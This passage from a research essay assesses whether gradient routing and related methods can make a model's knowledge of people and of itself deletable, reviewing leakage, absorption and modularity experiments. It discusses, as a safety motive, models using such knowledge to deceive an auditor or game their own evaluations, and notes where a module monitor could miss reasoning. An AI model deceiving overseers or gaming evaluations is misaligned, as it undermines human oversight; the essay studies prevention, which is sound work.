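Surprisingly, routing helps even with unlabelled text, although every parameter can learn from such text and the procedure doesn't restrict where the model stores what it learns. Much of the proposal depends on this text. Nobody will label more than a fraction of the novels, forum threads and news reports that show how people behave, so a model will learn most of what it knows about people from unlabelled text.

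### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues noticed in several experiments that routing some of the text on a subject seemed to localize knowledge of that subject more generally. They call this *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps.

1. Routing the labelled text to one region of the network creates units there that are useful for a broader subject.
2. Those units are also on when the model reads related text without a label, and they improve its predictions.
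3. Since the predictions are already good, the rest of the network has little left to learn from that text, and the same features don't develop there.

They put this forward as an explanation that fits their results, and did not measure the steps separately. The last step does follow from how the loss works. Let z be the raw score that the model gives to the correct next token, and p the probability that results. Then

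∂L/∂z = p − 1.

Suppose an unlabelled story reads "The squirrel ran up the" and the next word is "tree". If the kept parameters alone would give "tree" a probability of 0.1, the gradient is −0.9. If the removable units already encode knowledge of trees and raise the probability to 0.8, the gradient is only −0.2. Updates to all the parameters scale roughly with this gradient, so the kept parameters are updated less than a quarter as much as they would be otherwise.

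The same arithmetic can also keep knowledge out of the removable units. If the kept parameters already predict "tree" well, the removable units learn little, even from labelled stories. Where the knowledge ends up therefore depends a lot on which parameters learn a pattern first.

DEMix has a separate expert for each kind of text. Cloud and colleagues tested it on children's stories, with labels missing from some of the stories about trees. Unlabelled tree stories went to the general expert while the removable tree expert was off, so the general expert had to learn about trees on its own. It also had far more text to learn from. Whenever any labels were missing, deleting the tree expert and relying on the general one made the model better at tree stories.

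SGTM has a similar weakness, but only in its retain set. It switches off the removable parameters for that text, so they can't absorb anything from it. In the Spanish experiment described below, the retain set was entirely English, and this did no harm. Training on a retain set of software documentation would put knowledge of any people it mentions directly into the kept parameters. Annotators should leave a page unlabelled if they are unsure about it.

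The most vivid example of absorption comes from a 303-million-parameter model that Cloud and colleagues trained on educational web pages. They routed only the word "California". Wherever it was the next word, they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every entry except one in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry, as expected, but the unrouted words Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were also near the top. Adding a number to that entry was enough to make the model write about California.

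A very narrow label can attract related words. But the names of American states appear in similar sentences, which makes them easy to attract, and the experiment didn't test whether the rest of the network contained any knowledge of Oregon.

### Measuring what leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge is not absorbed. They had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then used SGTM to train models on both languages, with Spanish as the forget set. To simulate a classifier that misses some Spanish text, they moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

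They define *leakage* by comparison with ordinary training. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This gave them a curve from the amount of Spanish read to the resulting loss. They then took the Spanish loss of an SGTM model after ablation and found the point on the curve with the same loss. If that point corresponds to N_eq tokens of Spanish, and the SGTM model had read N_u unlabelled Spanish tokens, then

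leakage = N_eq / N_u.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the largest SGTM model, with 64 million parameters, read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two counts, 0.0067, is the leakage. At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

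Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. It fell even though the removable part stayed at one attention head and 64 MLP units per layer, so that its share of the MLP units dropped from an eighth to about 3%. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

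The measured leakage may understate how much Spanish the model kept, for two reasons. First, to keep the comparison across sizes simple, Shilov and colleagues left out the calibration they used elsewhere to correct for words a model has merely stopped producing. If ablation suppressed Spanish words that the kept parameters still partly encoded, the measured loss would be too high and the leakage too low. Second, a model learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million, so a leakage of 0.0067 doesn't mean that the model kept only 0.67% of the Spanish it would otherwise have learned.

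Low leakage also came with worse English prediction. With just 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any, but its final English loss was about the same as a model trained on filtered text had reached 80% of the way through its training.

The team also varied how many Spanish stories the labels missed and how many English stories were wrongly labelled as Spanish. When the labels missed some Spanish stories, SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at most of the error rates tested. Its advantage was largest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

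### Where the updates go

To investigate the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues looked at which parameters an unlabelled story would change. For each test story, they computed the *relative gradient norm*, |∇θ| / |θ|, separately for the removable and the kept parameters. Dividing the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters allows a fair comparison between a small group of parameters and a large one.

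As absorption predicts, Spanish stories mostly changed the removable parameters and English stories mostly changed the kept ones when all masking was turned off. The removable parameters also had much larger gradients on Spanish than on English.

The evidence from the kept parameters is weaker. Their gradients were nearly as large on Spanish stories as on English ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have little left to learn from Spanish. The team suggests that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. For instance, the Spanish updates might mostly help the kept parameters work with the removable ones, which would make those updates useless after deletion, but nobody has checked this.

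This test is also limited because the model had already completed its training with every Spanish story labelled. The test therefore shows that an existing separation tends to persist, but not that one will form while many labels are missing. The leakage results are better evidence that one will form under those conditions.

### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues found a similar effect with realistic subjects. They trained 400-million-parameter models on their mixture of general text and four specialised subjects, including virology, and hid the labels on half of it. On an unlabelled batch, GRAM switched on and trained the core and all four modules. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as core text.

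With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the four unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general ability was slightly lower, with a core ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99. Each unwanted subject made up only about 0.25% of the text, so absorption doesn't seem to need a forget set as large as the Spanish one.

The team got good results only after shrinking each module from 10% of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. This may be because all the modules are on for half the training, and large ones would take over work that the core must later do alone. The problem would be worse for a developer with mostly unlabelled text, since the removable part would be on for nearly all of training.

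Even a model that has never read any virology can predict much of a virology paper, because most of the words are ordinary English, so the ratio of 0.60 doesn't measure leakage. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they haven't tested that explanation directly. Their unlabelled batches were also easier than real ones in one respect, because each presumably came from a single source and so covered one subject, whereas a batch of ordinary web pages mixes subjects.

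### Applying the leakage figure to people

Suppose a corpus has 300 billion unlabelled tokens that reveal something about people, and that the leakage is the same as for Spanish. Then

300 billion × 0.0067 ≈ 2 billion.

After ablation, the model would know roughly as much about people as an ordinary model trained on 2 billion tokens of such text, or about 15,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each. The full range of 0.005 to 0.02 gives 1.5 to 6 billion tokens. This would be a large reduction, but a model trained on thousands of novels could still know a good deal about what people want and how they react.

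For self-knowledge, the token totals are smaller, but each fact takes fewer tokens to state. If a billion unlabelled tokens concerned AI, the same leakage would leave the model with knowledge equivalent to 6.7 million tokens. A clear account of how a developer tests its models might take only a few thousand. An average over a whole language is weak evidence about whether the model would retain one such account after the deletion.

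The figure for people could be too high or too low. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens would have far more than 64 million parameters, and if leakage keeps falling with size, the true number would be lower. But Shilov and colleagues measured 0.0067 with four labelled Spanish tokens for every unlabelled one. To match that ratio, the developer would need 1.2 trillion labelled tokens about people to go with the 300 billion unlabelled ones. Even at the highest unlabelled share in the reported range, 40%, they would need 450 billion labelled tokens. A real project would probably have a small labelled part and a very large unlabelled one, which could make the true number higher.

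A forget set that makes up most of the corpus does not by itself make the method fail. The method worked when Spanish was 718 million of the 1.2 billion tokens, about 60%. But the other 40% was fluent English with no Spanish in it, so the kept parameters could learn grammar and storytelling from that text. For knowledge of humans, there is no equally large body of fluent prose without people.

I would put more weight on how easy Spanish is to recognise. A model can usually identify the language within a word or two, so units that specialise in Spanish can switch on at once and stay on until the story ends. Human behaviour has no such marker. In "He said the report was fine and went home early", the man may have left out of resentment or for a dental appointment, and a reader needs the surrounding pages to tell which. If the removable units don't switch on, they can't improve the prediction,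 and the kept parameters will learn from the sentence as usual.

The Spanish and English stories were also translations of one another, so deleting Spanish removed the language but left everything the model had learned about the characters from the English versions. The experiment succeeded because its aim was to remove the language. The same deletion would have removed almost none of what the model learned from them about children and their parents.

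### When the labels miss a whole kind of text

Real classifiers miss the text that looks least like their training examples, so their mistakes aren't random. A classifier for knowledge of humans would catch psychology textbooks and advice columns but often miss a motive that a novelist implies in passing. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as an open question.

If labels are missing at random, the labelled text is a fair sample of the unlabelled text, so the removable units train on the same kind of material that they later have to absorb. But if the labels miss a whole kind of text, those units must absorb material unlike anything they were trained on.

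Some existing experiments left relevant text unlabeled. In the virology test by Cloud and colleagues, the labels covered only 20 words, yet the loss on other words in virology text stayed higher even after retraining. In the Wikipedia test, the labels picked out biology articles but missed the biology in articles on medicine. The model trained with SGTM had those medical articles in its training data, but it still ended up with less biology knowledge than a model whose training data excluded only the biology articles. This is probably because some of the biology in the medical articles had gone into the removable part.

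SGTM did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the filter that dropped only biology articles. Shilov and colleagues expected some loss there, since biology helps with medicine, but absorption may also draw related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep into the deletable parameters. If those parameters absorbed knowledge of people's motives from ordinary prose, deleting them could also remove much of what else the model learned from that prose.

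Cloud and colleagues tested much sparser labels in an experiment outside language modelling. They trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and wanted it to go only to the diamond. They could label an episode only when they could see which one the agent had reached. The agent could tell in advance which squares they were watching. With ordinary training, it avoided ghosts on watched squares but went to nearby ghosts on unwatched ones. With gradient routing, each labelled episode trained only the part of the network assigned to whichever object the agent had reached, and unlabelled episodes trained the whole network. The part for reaching diamonds then worked on its own. With labels on 5% of episodes, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

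This is encouraging because the two behaviours ended up in separate parts even though the agent could distinguish watched squares from unwatched ones. But the result may not carry over to text, because walking to a ghost takes the same skill whether or not anyone is watching, while a textbook on shame and a novel about a guilty daughter have much less in common.

Suppose the textbook says that people who feel ashamed avoid eye contact. The textbook is labeled, so only the removable units learn from it. The novel is unlabeled and contains the sentence "When her father came in, she looked at the floor." For absorption to work, the units trained on the textbook would have to switch on without any mention of shame and then make "floor" more likely. Language models can sometimes apply a general statement to a specific case, so this isn't impossible.

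The kept parameters would probably learn to recognize shame before the removable units did, because they learn from all the unlabelled examples, and fiction and conversation are far more common than psychology textbooks. They could train on thousands of scenes in which an ashamed character looks away before the removable units had learned to use a sentence about shame to make predictions. When the model then trained on a textbook, the removable units would need to learn only the terminology, because the kept parameters would already supply the intuition. Deleting the removable units would leave a model that can still tell when somebody feels shame, even though it can't define the word.

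Nobody has tested this, and leakage would be hard to measure for real human behaviour. The curve for Spanish started from models that had read no Spanish. A similar curve for people would need a model that had read a full corpus with no people in it.

Researchers could avoid the problem by writing stories about an invented behaviour, such as imaginary creatures that hum after telling a lie. Some stories would state the rule, while others would only show a creature lying and then humming. They would label only the stories that state the rule, train a small model with SGTM, delete the removable part and check whether the model still predicted that a liar would hum. Since the habit appears nowhere else, they could train comparison models on known amounts of text about it and calculate leakage exactly. Models of the size used for the Spanish test would probably be large enough.

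Developers also have some control over which labels are missing. Randomly missing labels seem to do much less harm than filtering would suggest, so it may be better to label a random sample of the corpus carefully than to run a cheap classifier over all of it. A large language model could read each sampled document in full and look for implied motives as well as psychological terms. The sample would include novels and arguments in roughly the same proportions as the corpus. But it would have to be large, because the published leakage figures stop at 60% unlabelled, and labelling even 40% of a trillion-token corpus this way would be very expensive.

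## Can knowledge of humans be separated from ordinary text?

Better labels will help only if a model's knowledge of humans can be separated from everything else it learns from the same text. No published experiment appears to have filtered, masked or routed text about psychology, social situations or theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels) during pretraining. The evidence for and against separability is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from models that were not trained to support deletion.

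### Damage and leftovers

Deleting parameters can damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep or leave the unwanted knowledge in place. Both failures come from entanglement, which Cloud and colleagues describe as dependence between the computations a network learns for different tasks. For example, much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A model that never read about weapons might therefore work out the rest from general sources, and a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology.

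Cloud and colleagues think routing could do better because it could localize a narrower set of abilities. But they concede in a footnote that removing an ability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, and they claim only that routing could plausibly make the trade-off more efficient.

A toy example shows why the trade-off can't disappear. Suppose a model has 100 internal features that help it understand people, and 30 of them also help it with medicine. If all 100 are in the removable parameters, deletion also removes the 30 that the model needs for medicine. If the 30 shared features are in the kept parameters, the model's medical ability is unharmed, but the restricted variant still has 30% of the features for understanding people. Routing can influence where the shared features go, but each must be either kept or deleted, so the size of the overlap matters more than the choice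 of training method.

### The reward for working out who is writing

The main reason to expect a large overlap is that people write text for a purpose. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs, goals and other properties of a passage's likely author, even though no document comes with a record of its author's state of mind.

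Let c be the text so far, x the next token, and a the kind of author. Then

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c).

A model will predict better if its output is close to this sum, even if it doesn't calculate the sum explicitly. Suppose lecturers and students write equally often on a mathematics site. At some point in a proof, a lecturer would write "clearly" with probability 0.04 and a student with probability 0.002. A model that can't tell them apart gives the word a probability of 0.021, so its loss is 3.86 if the word appears. If the earlier wording makes the model 90% confident that a lecturer is writing, the probability rises to 0.036 and the loss falls to 3.32.

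The average saving from knowing the kind of author exactly is

E[−log p(x | c)] − E[−log p(x | a, c)] = I(x; a | c),

where the right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the next token and the author, given the text so far. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the author makes no difference to what comes next. In a table of computed values it is close to zero. In an opinion column it is probably large, since two columnists can take the same opening paragraph in opposite directions. Training therefore rewards inference about authors on almost every page, though much less on some pages than on others.

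Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that large language models could guess where Reddit users lived and other personal details from comments that never stated them. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes could read a chat model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and economic status from its internal activations. When they altered these estimates, the model's answers changed.

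However, the formula is weaker support for entanglement than it may seem. It requires only some hidden variable that helps to predict text, and "lecturer" could be little more than a style with its own typical words, like a dialect. A model might recognise many dialects without being able to predict what would persuade the people who speak them. To win over an auditor, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a system has to predict how that person will react to a design they haven't yet seen. Chen and colleagues' result falls between these two abilities, because a model that adapts its answers to its estimate of the user is doing more than recognising a style but may still be far from able to plan a deception.

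### Handwritten digits

Two categories can share features even when they look easy to separate. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an *autoencoder* for images of handwritten digits, a network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. When the training data was filtered to include only the digits 0 to 4, or only 5 to 9, the 32 numbers still allowed fairly accurate reconstruction of the digits left out, presumably because all ten digits are made of similar strokes.

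The team then trained on all ten digits and routed 0 to 4 into one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 into the other half. To check the separation, they trained an extra decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone, without letting its training affect the encoding. This decoder rebuilt 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it gave nearly the same output regardless of the image. The result barely varied across 20 runs.

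Routing had some help here. To make the two halves specialise, the team added a penalty on the size of the encoding, so that the loss took the form

L = reconstruction error + λ · Σᵢ |eᵢ|,

where the e's are the 32 numbers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty presumably pushes the second half towards zero on digits that it gets no credit for rebuilding.

The experiment is good evidence that routing can separate things that filtering leaves mixed, but the result is harder to apply to people. Half of an autoencoder can be inactive for every image of a 3 without losing anything it needs for a 7. But a person writes every question a language model has to answer, so the parameters that are kept have to be active even when a person is involved.

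### Social reasoning in models trained normally

The best evidence that knowledge of humans can be separated from ordinary text comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). Neuroscientists have found that different networks in the human brain support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. The team tested whether language models develop a similar division without being designed to. They ran six open models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. Nine of these were social tasks, which covered emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

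Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For example, one prompt states that Ali has just won a competition and asks how he feels, and its partner states that he has just lost. For every unit in the model's MLPs, the team calculated

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the changed prompt) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that unit. A unit scores highly if it responds to the changed detail and also affects the answer. For each task, they picked out the top 0.1% of units.

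These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The team then disabled one task's units by replacing their activations with those from the changed prompt, and tested the model on the other tasks. Setting the units to zero gave similar results.

| Domain of the disabled units | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop in accuracy on other domains |
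|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disabling units that matter for social reasoning did little harm to grammar, arithmetic, code or physics (last column). This is encouraging for anyone who wants a technical assistant that doesn't understand people.

But the same row shows that much social knowledge remains. The drop of 7.9% is the smallest of the four. Since the models' average accuracy in each domain started between 81% and 85%, they would still have answered roughly three-quarters of the other social questions correctly. This is partly because two tasks in the same domain share only a minority of their most important units, so disabling the units for one social task leaves most of those for another untouched. A developer would have to find the units for a great many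 social tasks and know in advance which tasks to include. The domains aren't fully separate either, since the overlap between them is 3.0%, while two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% or less.

Guo and colleagues' work on athletes points to another weakness. Searching for the largest effects on an answer can miss the stored knowledge behind it. Han and colleagues searched for units in much the same way and found most of the important reasoning units in the middle and later layers. A model without its "social" units might therefore still represent what Ali feels but be worse at reporting it.

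Their explanation for the division is more useful to a developer than the units themselves. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to deduce which suspects remain, guess at motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same units handled all of this, learning one kind of problem would disrupt what the model knew about the others. Han and colleagues think this interference may be enough to separate different kinds of reasoning into different units, even when they occur in the same sentence.

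If they are right, ordinary training already tends to give social reasoning its own units, and the developer would only have to use routing to influence where those units form. But routing a whole novel to the removable parameters would still send what the novel teaches about deduction and physics there too.

The team found no such division among kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, an early and much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated only language from everything else. Researchers have tested routing mostly on small models, so if one failed to separate social reasoning from other reasoning, that would be poor evidence about whether a larger model could.

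Other searches have given less clear results. Han and colleagues note that a 2025 study of "language units", using a method from brain imaging, found units that language tasks depended on but had mixed results for reasoning. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) is about Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model with 128 experts in each layer. According to its subtitle, apparent modularity among the experts "mostly dissolves" in a pre-registered test.

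### Parameters behind a false-belief test

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual parameters that theory of mind depends on. They used false-belief stories, which psychologists also use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam believes is in it.

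For each parameter i, they estimated how sensitive the model's performance on n such stories was to small changes, using the average squared gradient

Fᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²,

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the loss on story j with respect to that parameter. They selected the most sensitive parameters in each weight matrix and then removed from the selection any that also mattered for ordinary web text. Finally, they overwrote the remaining ones with the average value of the other parameters in the matrix. This changed at most 0.005% of the parameters. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no comparable effect.

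| Model | Theory-of-mind score | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 → 42.9 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

The drops in the top three rows are weaker evidence for localization than they appear, because Wu and colleagues tried a range of selection sizes for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. The average for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also hides a rise from 18.5 to 54.5 on one of the false-belief tasks after the change that was supposed to impair the model.

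The general damage was often worse than the paper suggests when it calls the changes in perplexity marginal. For Llama 3 8B, the loss rose from 1.81 to 2.01. If loss falls with training compute at the illustrative rate used earlier (an α of 0.1), that is equivalent to losing nearly two-thirds of the model's training compute. Llama 3.2 3B lost almost nothing by this measure, though its theory-of-mind score also fell less.

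The affected models also became worse at copying passages from their input, especially long ones, and most did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way most of these models encode word order. *Rotary position embedding* rotates a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on the token's position, which gives attention heads information about how far apart two words are. The sensitive parameters were concentrated in the weights that work with these rotations. Jamba doesn't use rotary embeddings, and the team found no parameters in it that produced a similar drop.

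So these parameters probably don't hold knowledge of people. A reader who loses track of details and their order would struggle to follow a false-belief story, but would also struggle with a long proof or a chemical procedure. Deleting these parameters would make the model worse at technical subjects and could well leave its ideas about belief and deception intact.

### A model with a social expert

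In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built the division into the model instead of searching for it. They made four copies of every layer in small pretrained models, and the copies became experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert.

Training had three stages.

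1. The team collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning questions. A language model assigned each sentence to one of the four experts, and each expert trained on its own sentences.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 general examples without assigning any sentences to experts.

The division largely remained after the third stage, although the labelled examples were a tiny part of the total. The team tested the routers on a thousand short sentences that people had rated for how much they concerned mental states. The probability of choosing the social expert had a correlation of 0.7 with those ratings.

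Removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Removing the social expert slightly improved scores on both, even though GSM8K consists of school word problems in which people buy, share and save things. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark. Some tasks in a broader reasoning benchmark drew on several experts at once.

Deleting the social expert would leave much of the original model's knowledge of people in the language and world experts. Each expert began as a complete copy of a layer from that model, which had already been trained on a great deal of text about people. Training on a few thousand examples gave each copy a speciality but is unlikely to have erased everything else in it. The experiment shows which expert the model relies on, but not which experts hold the knowledge.

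A fairer test would start the experts from random values and keep them separate throughout pretraining, as gradient routing tries to do. It should probably also separate the attention heads. AlKhamissi and colleagues copied whole layers, including attention, because models with separate MLPs but shared attention didn't specialise as clearly at some sizes. A GRAM module for human behaviour would have no attention heads of its own, so it might also specialise less clearly.

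The team also applied tests from neuroscience that compare a model's responses to contrasting sets of texts. These tests identified the logic expert but were less effective at finding the social one, possibly because the social reasoning test used only ten pairs of stories. That test worked better in the larger of the two main models, and the team suggests that a model has to acquire theory of mind before anyone can locate it.

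### Tracing social reasoning back to its sources

The closest thing to the missing pretraining experiment is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), which looks at the training text instead of the network. It estimates how much each kind of document contributed to the abilities of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The basic idea is simple. If a training step on document z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), the loss on a test question q changes by approximately

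ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z).

A document helped with the question if the document's gradient and the question's gradient point in similar directions. Scores for single documents are very noisy, so the researchers added them up within each of 576 kinds of web page, formed by combining the 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues had defined. They compared a test of reasoning about everyday social situations (SocialIQA) with one about school science, and exam questions on social science with exam questions on science and mathematics.

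Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the corpus. Surprisingly, the contrast was weaker for factual knowledge, because the same encyclopedias and study guides cover both psychology and chemistry. Stories show how people behave, such as what a hurt friend is likely to do next, but contain very little chemistry.

The researchers tested part of this by making the model unlearn the kinds of pages that had scored highly. Unlearning literature lowered the SocialIQA score more than the random baselines did. This gives developers a better starting point than picking topics by intuition and suggests fiction belongs in the forget set.

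Comparing a social test with a science test doesn't show that the overlap is small, because text that helps both equally cancels out. That is the entangled text a developer most needs to know about. Unlearning after training also can't show what a model would have learned if the literature had been missing from the start. It might have picked up the same intuitions from forum arguments and news. A team could test this with existing tools by training two small models, one without the pages that contribute most to social reasoning and one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text, and comparing them on both kinds of test.

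### Theory, behaviour and the author

Explicit psychological theory is probably the easiest part to remove, because it resembles medicine, and the models that lost their medical knowledge kept most of their knowledge of biology. But deleting it achieves little, since people can lie very well without having read any psychology.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of observed human behaviour can be separated from ordinary text. The work on OLMo suggests that the model learns much of this knowledge from identifiable kinds of text, and the work on brain-like modules suggests that the knowledge ends up in fairly distinct units. It therefore looks possible to delete it without damaging mathematics or chemistry, as long as the model has enough other prose from which to learn English. The bigger worry is that some of the knowledge would remain. Disabling the units for one social task had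 little effect on the other social tasks, and even the low leakage in the Spanish experiment would leave a large model with the equivalent of thousands of novels.

Inference about the author is the hardest part of a model's knowledge of humans to separate from ordinary text, because the model learns it from that text and needs it to understand that text. If a chemist describes a reaction and asks, "Why is my yield so low?", a useful assistant has to infer that the chemist wants likely causes to check, in a sensible order, and not a definition of yield. Deleting this ability would make the model worse at every subject, but keeping it would leave the model with some of what it needs to work out what an auditor wants to hear.

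A developer might find a middle way by keeping a model's inferences about what a request means while removing its inferences about the person behind it, such as how confident they are or what they tend to overlook. Chen and colleagues read and altered a chat model's estimates of separate user traits, which is slight evidence that a model represents at least some traits separately from the request. But people often reveal what they want and what they're like in the same words. An assistant can infer from "Sorry, this is probably a stupid question" both that it should explain the basics and that the user may not challenge its answer.

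### Mathematics, chemistry, medicine and economics

How much this matters depends on the subject the restricted variant is for. In the table below, the first word in each cell is the likely damage to the model's performance in that subject if deletion works. The second is how much knowledge of people text on that subject would put back into the kept parameters. No experiment has measured either, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

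| Subject to keep | Explicit theory | Observed behaviour | Inference about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Low, low | Low, low | Moderate, moderate |
| Chemistry | Low, low | Low, low | Moderate, moderate |
| Medicine | Moderate, moderate | High, high | High, high |
| Economics | High, high | High, high | Moderate, high |

The evidence for separation is strongest for mathematics. Removing the social expert did not harm mathematical performance, and formal reasoning used largely different units from social reasoning. Mathematical text also contains little about human behaviour. The knowledge of humans it still involves is mostly inference about authors, since textbook authors anticipate their readers' mistakes.

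Nobody has tested chemistry this directly, but most of it should resemble mathematics. The exceptions are tasks that depend on how people will use the chemistry. A safety procedure, for example, has to allow for a tired technician who skips a step, and a model without knowledge of human behaviour might design one that works only if everybody follows it perfectly. A developer could have people review anything that other people will operate, though this would be less convenient.

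Medicine is much harder to separate from knowledge of humans. Rathi and Radford could leave psychology and psychiatry out of their definition of medicine because they wanted to remove medicine. A developer who wants to keep it needs some knowledge from those fields. Patients understate how much they drink, stop taking tablets when they feel better, and mention the important symptom only as they are leaving. A model that didn't know this would take every medical history at face value. Case reports are among the texts that teach this, but training the kept parameters on them would also teach the model about fear, shame and denial. A narrower assistant, such as one that works only on protein structures or drug chemistry, would avoid most of this conflict.

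Economics may not be worth attempting, because much of the subject is knowledge of humans. A restricted variant could still calculate the best bid in an auction, given a description of what each bidder wants, and fit a statistical model to a table of prices. But it couldn't predict what real bidders want or whether they would panic. For the model to answer such questions, the developer would have to keep research on how people misjudge risk and respond to prices, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence them.

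A partial separation might still be useful where deletion would do too much damage. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a localized module instead of deleting it, since strong activity in the module would show that the model was using the ability. Garrabrant hoped for something similar when he proposed distinguishing systems that think about physics from systems that think about people. Monitoring would work best in subjects that require little knowledge of people. In a chemistry assistant, strong activity in the module for human behaviour would be unusual enough to investigate, but an economics assistant would activate it with almost every answer. The monitor would also miss any reasoning about people that relied on knowledge in parameters outside the module.

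## Can a model's knowledge of itself be separated?

A model's self-knowledge looks easier to separate from ordinary text than its knowledge of humans, because people wrote about other subjects for centuries before anyone wrote about language models. A developer could route every page about AI to the deletable parameters and still have fluent prose left to train the kept ones.

A module trained on text about AI would hold only part of a model's knowledge of itself. The model also learns about itself during *post-training*, the further training that makes it an assistant with a name and a role, and it can work out facts about itself that no document states.

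### Knowing about AI and knowing that one is an AI

In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess". A language model could likewise know how developers test chatbots without connecting this to itself. It needs both the facts and the connection to game its own evaluations.

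Pretraining text supplies many of the facts. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the origin of the connection in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had released copies saved during training. The study also compared two pretraining corpora with two collections of post-training text. Stock sentences in which an AI denies being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the sample conversations used afterwards. Those conversations make up only about 0.015% of training, around 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion. Training on them made first-person AI language the default. A later stage, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, then suppressed claims to be conscious.

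When Šekrst asked the same questions without the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, the tuned models mostly went back to describing themselves as they had before post-training. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger model with more post-training may keep its role more consistently.

Both findings should help a developer who wants to route this knowledge. Because people chose the sample conversations, the developer knows which text teaches the model its role. The formatting also gives the removable parameters a reliable cue, since the marker that opens the assistant's turn is even easier to recognise than Spanish. If routing continued through post-training, which nobody appears to have tried, units that represent "I am an AI" could switch on at that marker and absorb much of what the model learns from the text after it.

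### Robots, software and the first person

Text about AI may be less rare and harder to spot than claimed. To remove it from a pretraining corpus, Tice and colleagues used a list of terms that covered general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The list flagged 9.3% of the data. O'Brien and colleagues' biology keywords flagged slightly less, 8% of documents, and most of those turned out to be harmless. Many of the AI matches may be false alarms too, but a forget set built this way would not be small.

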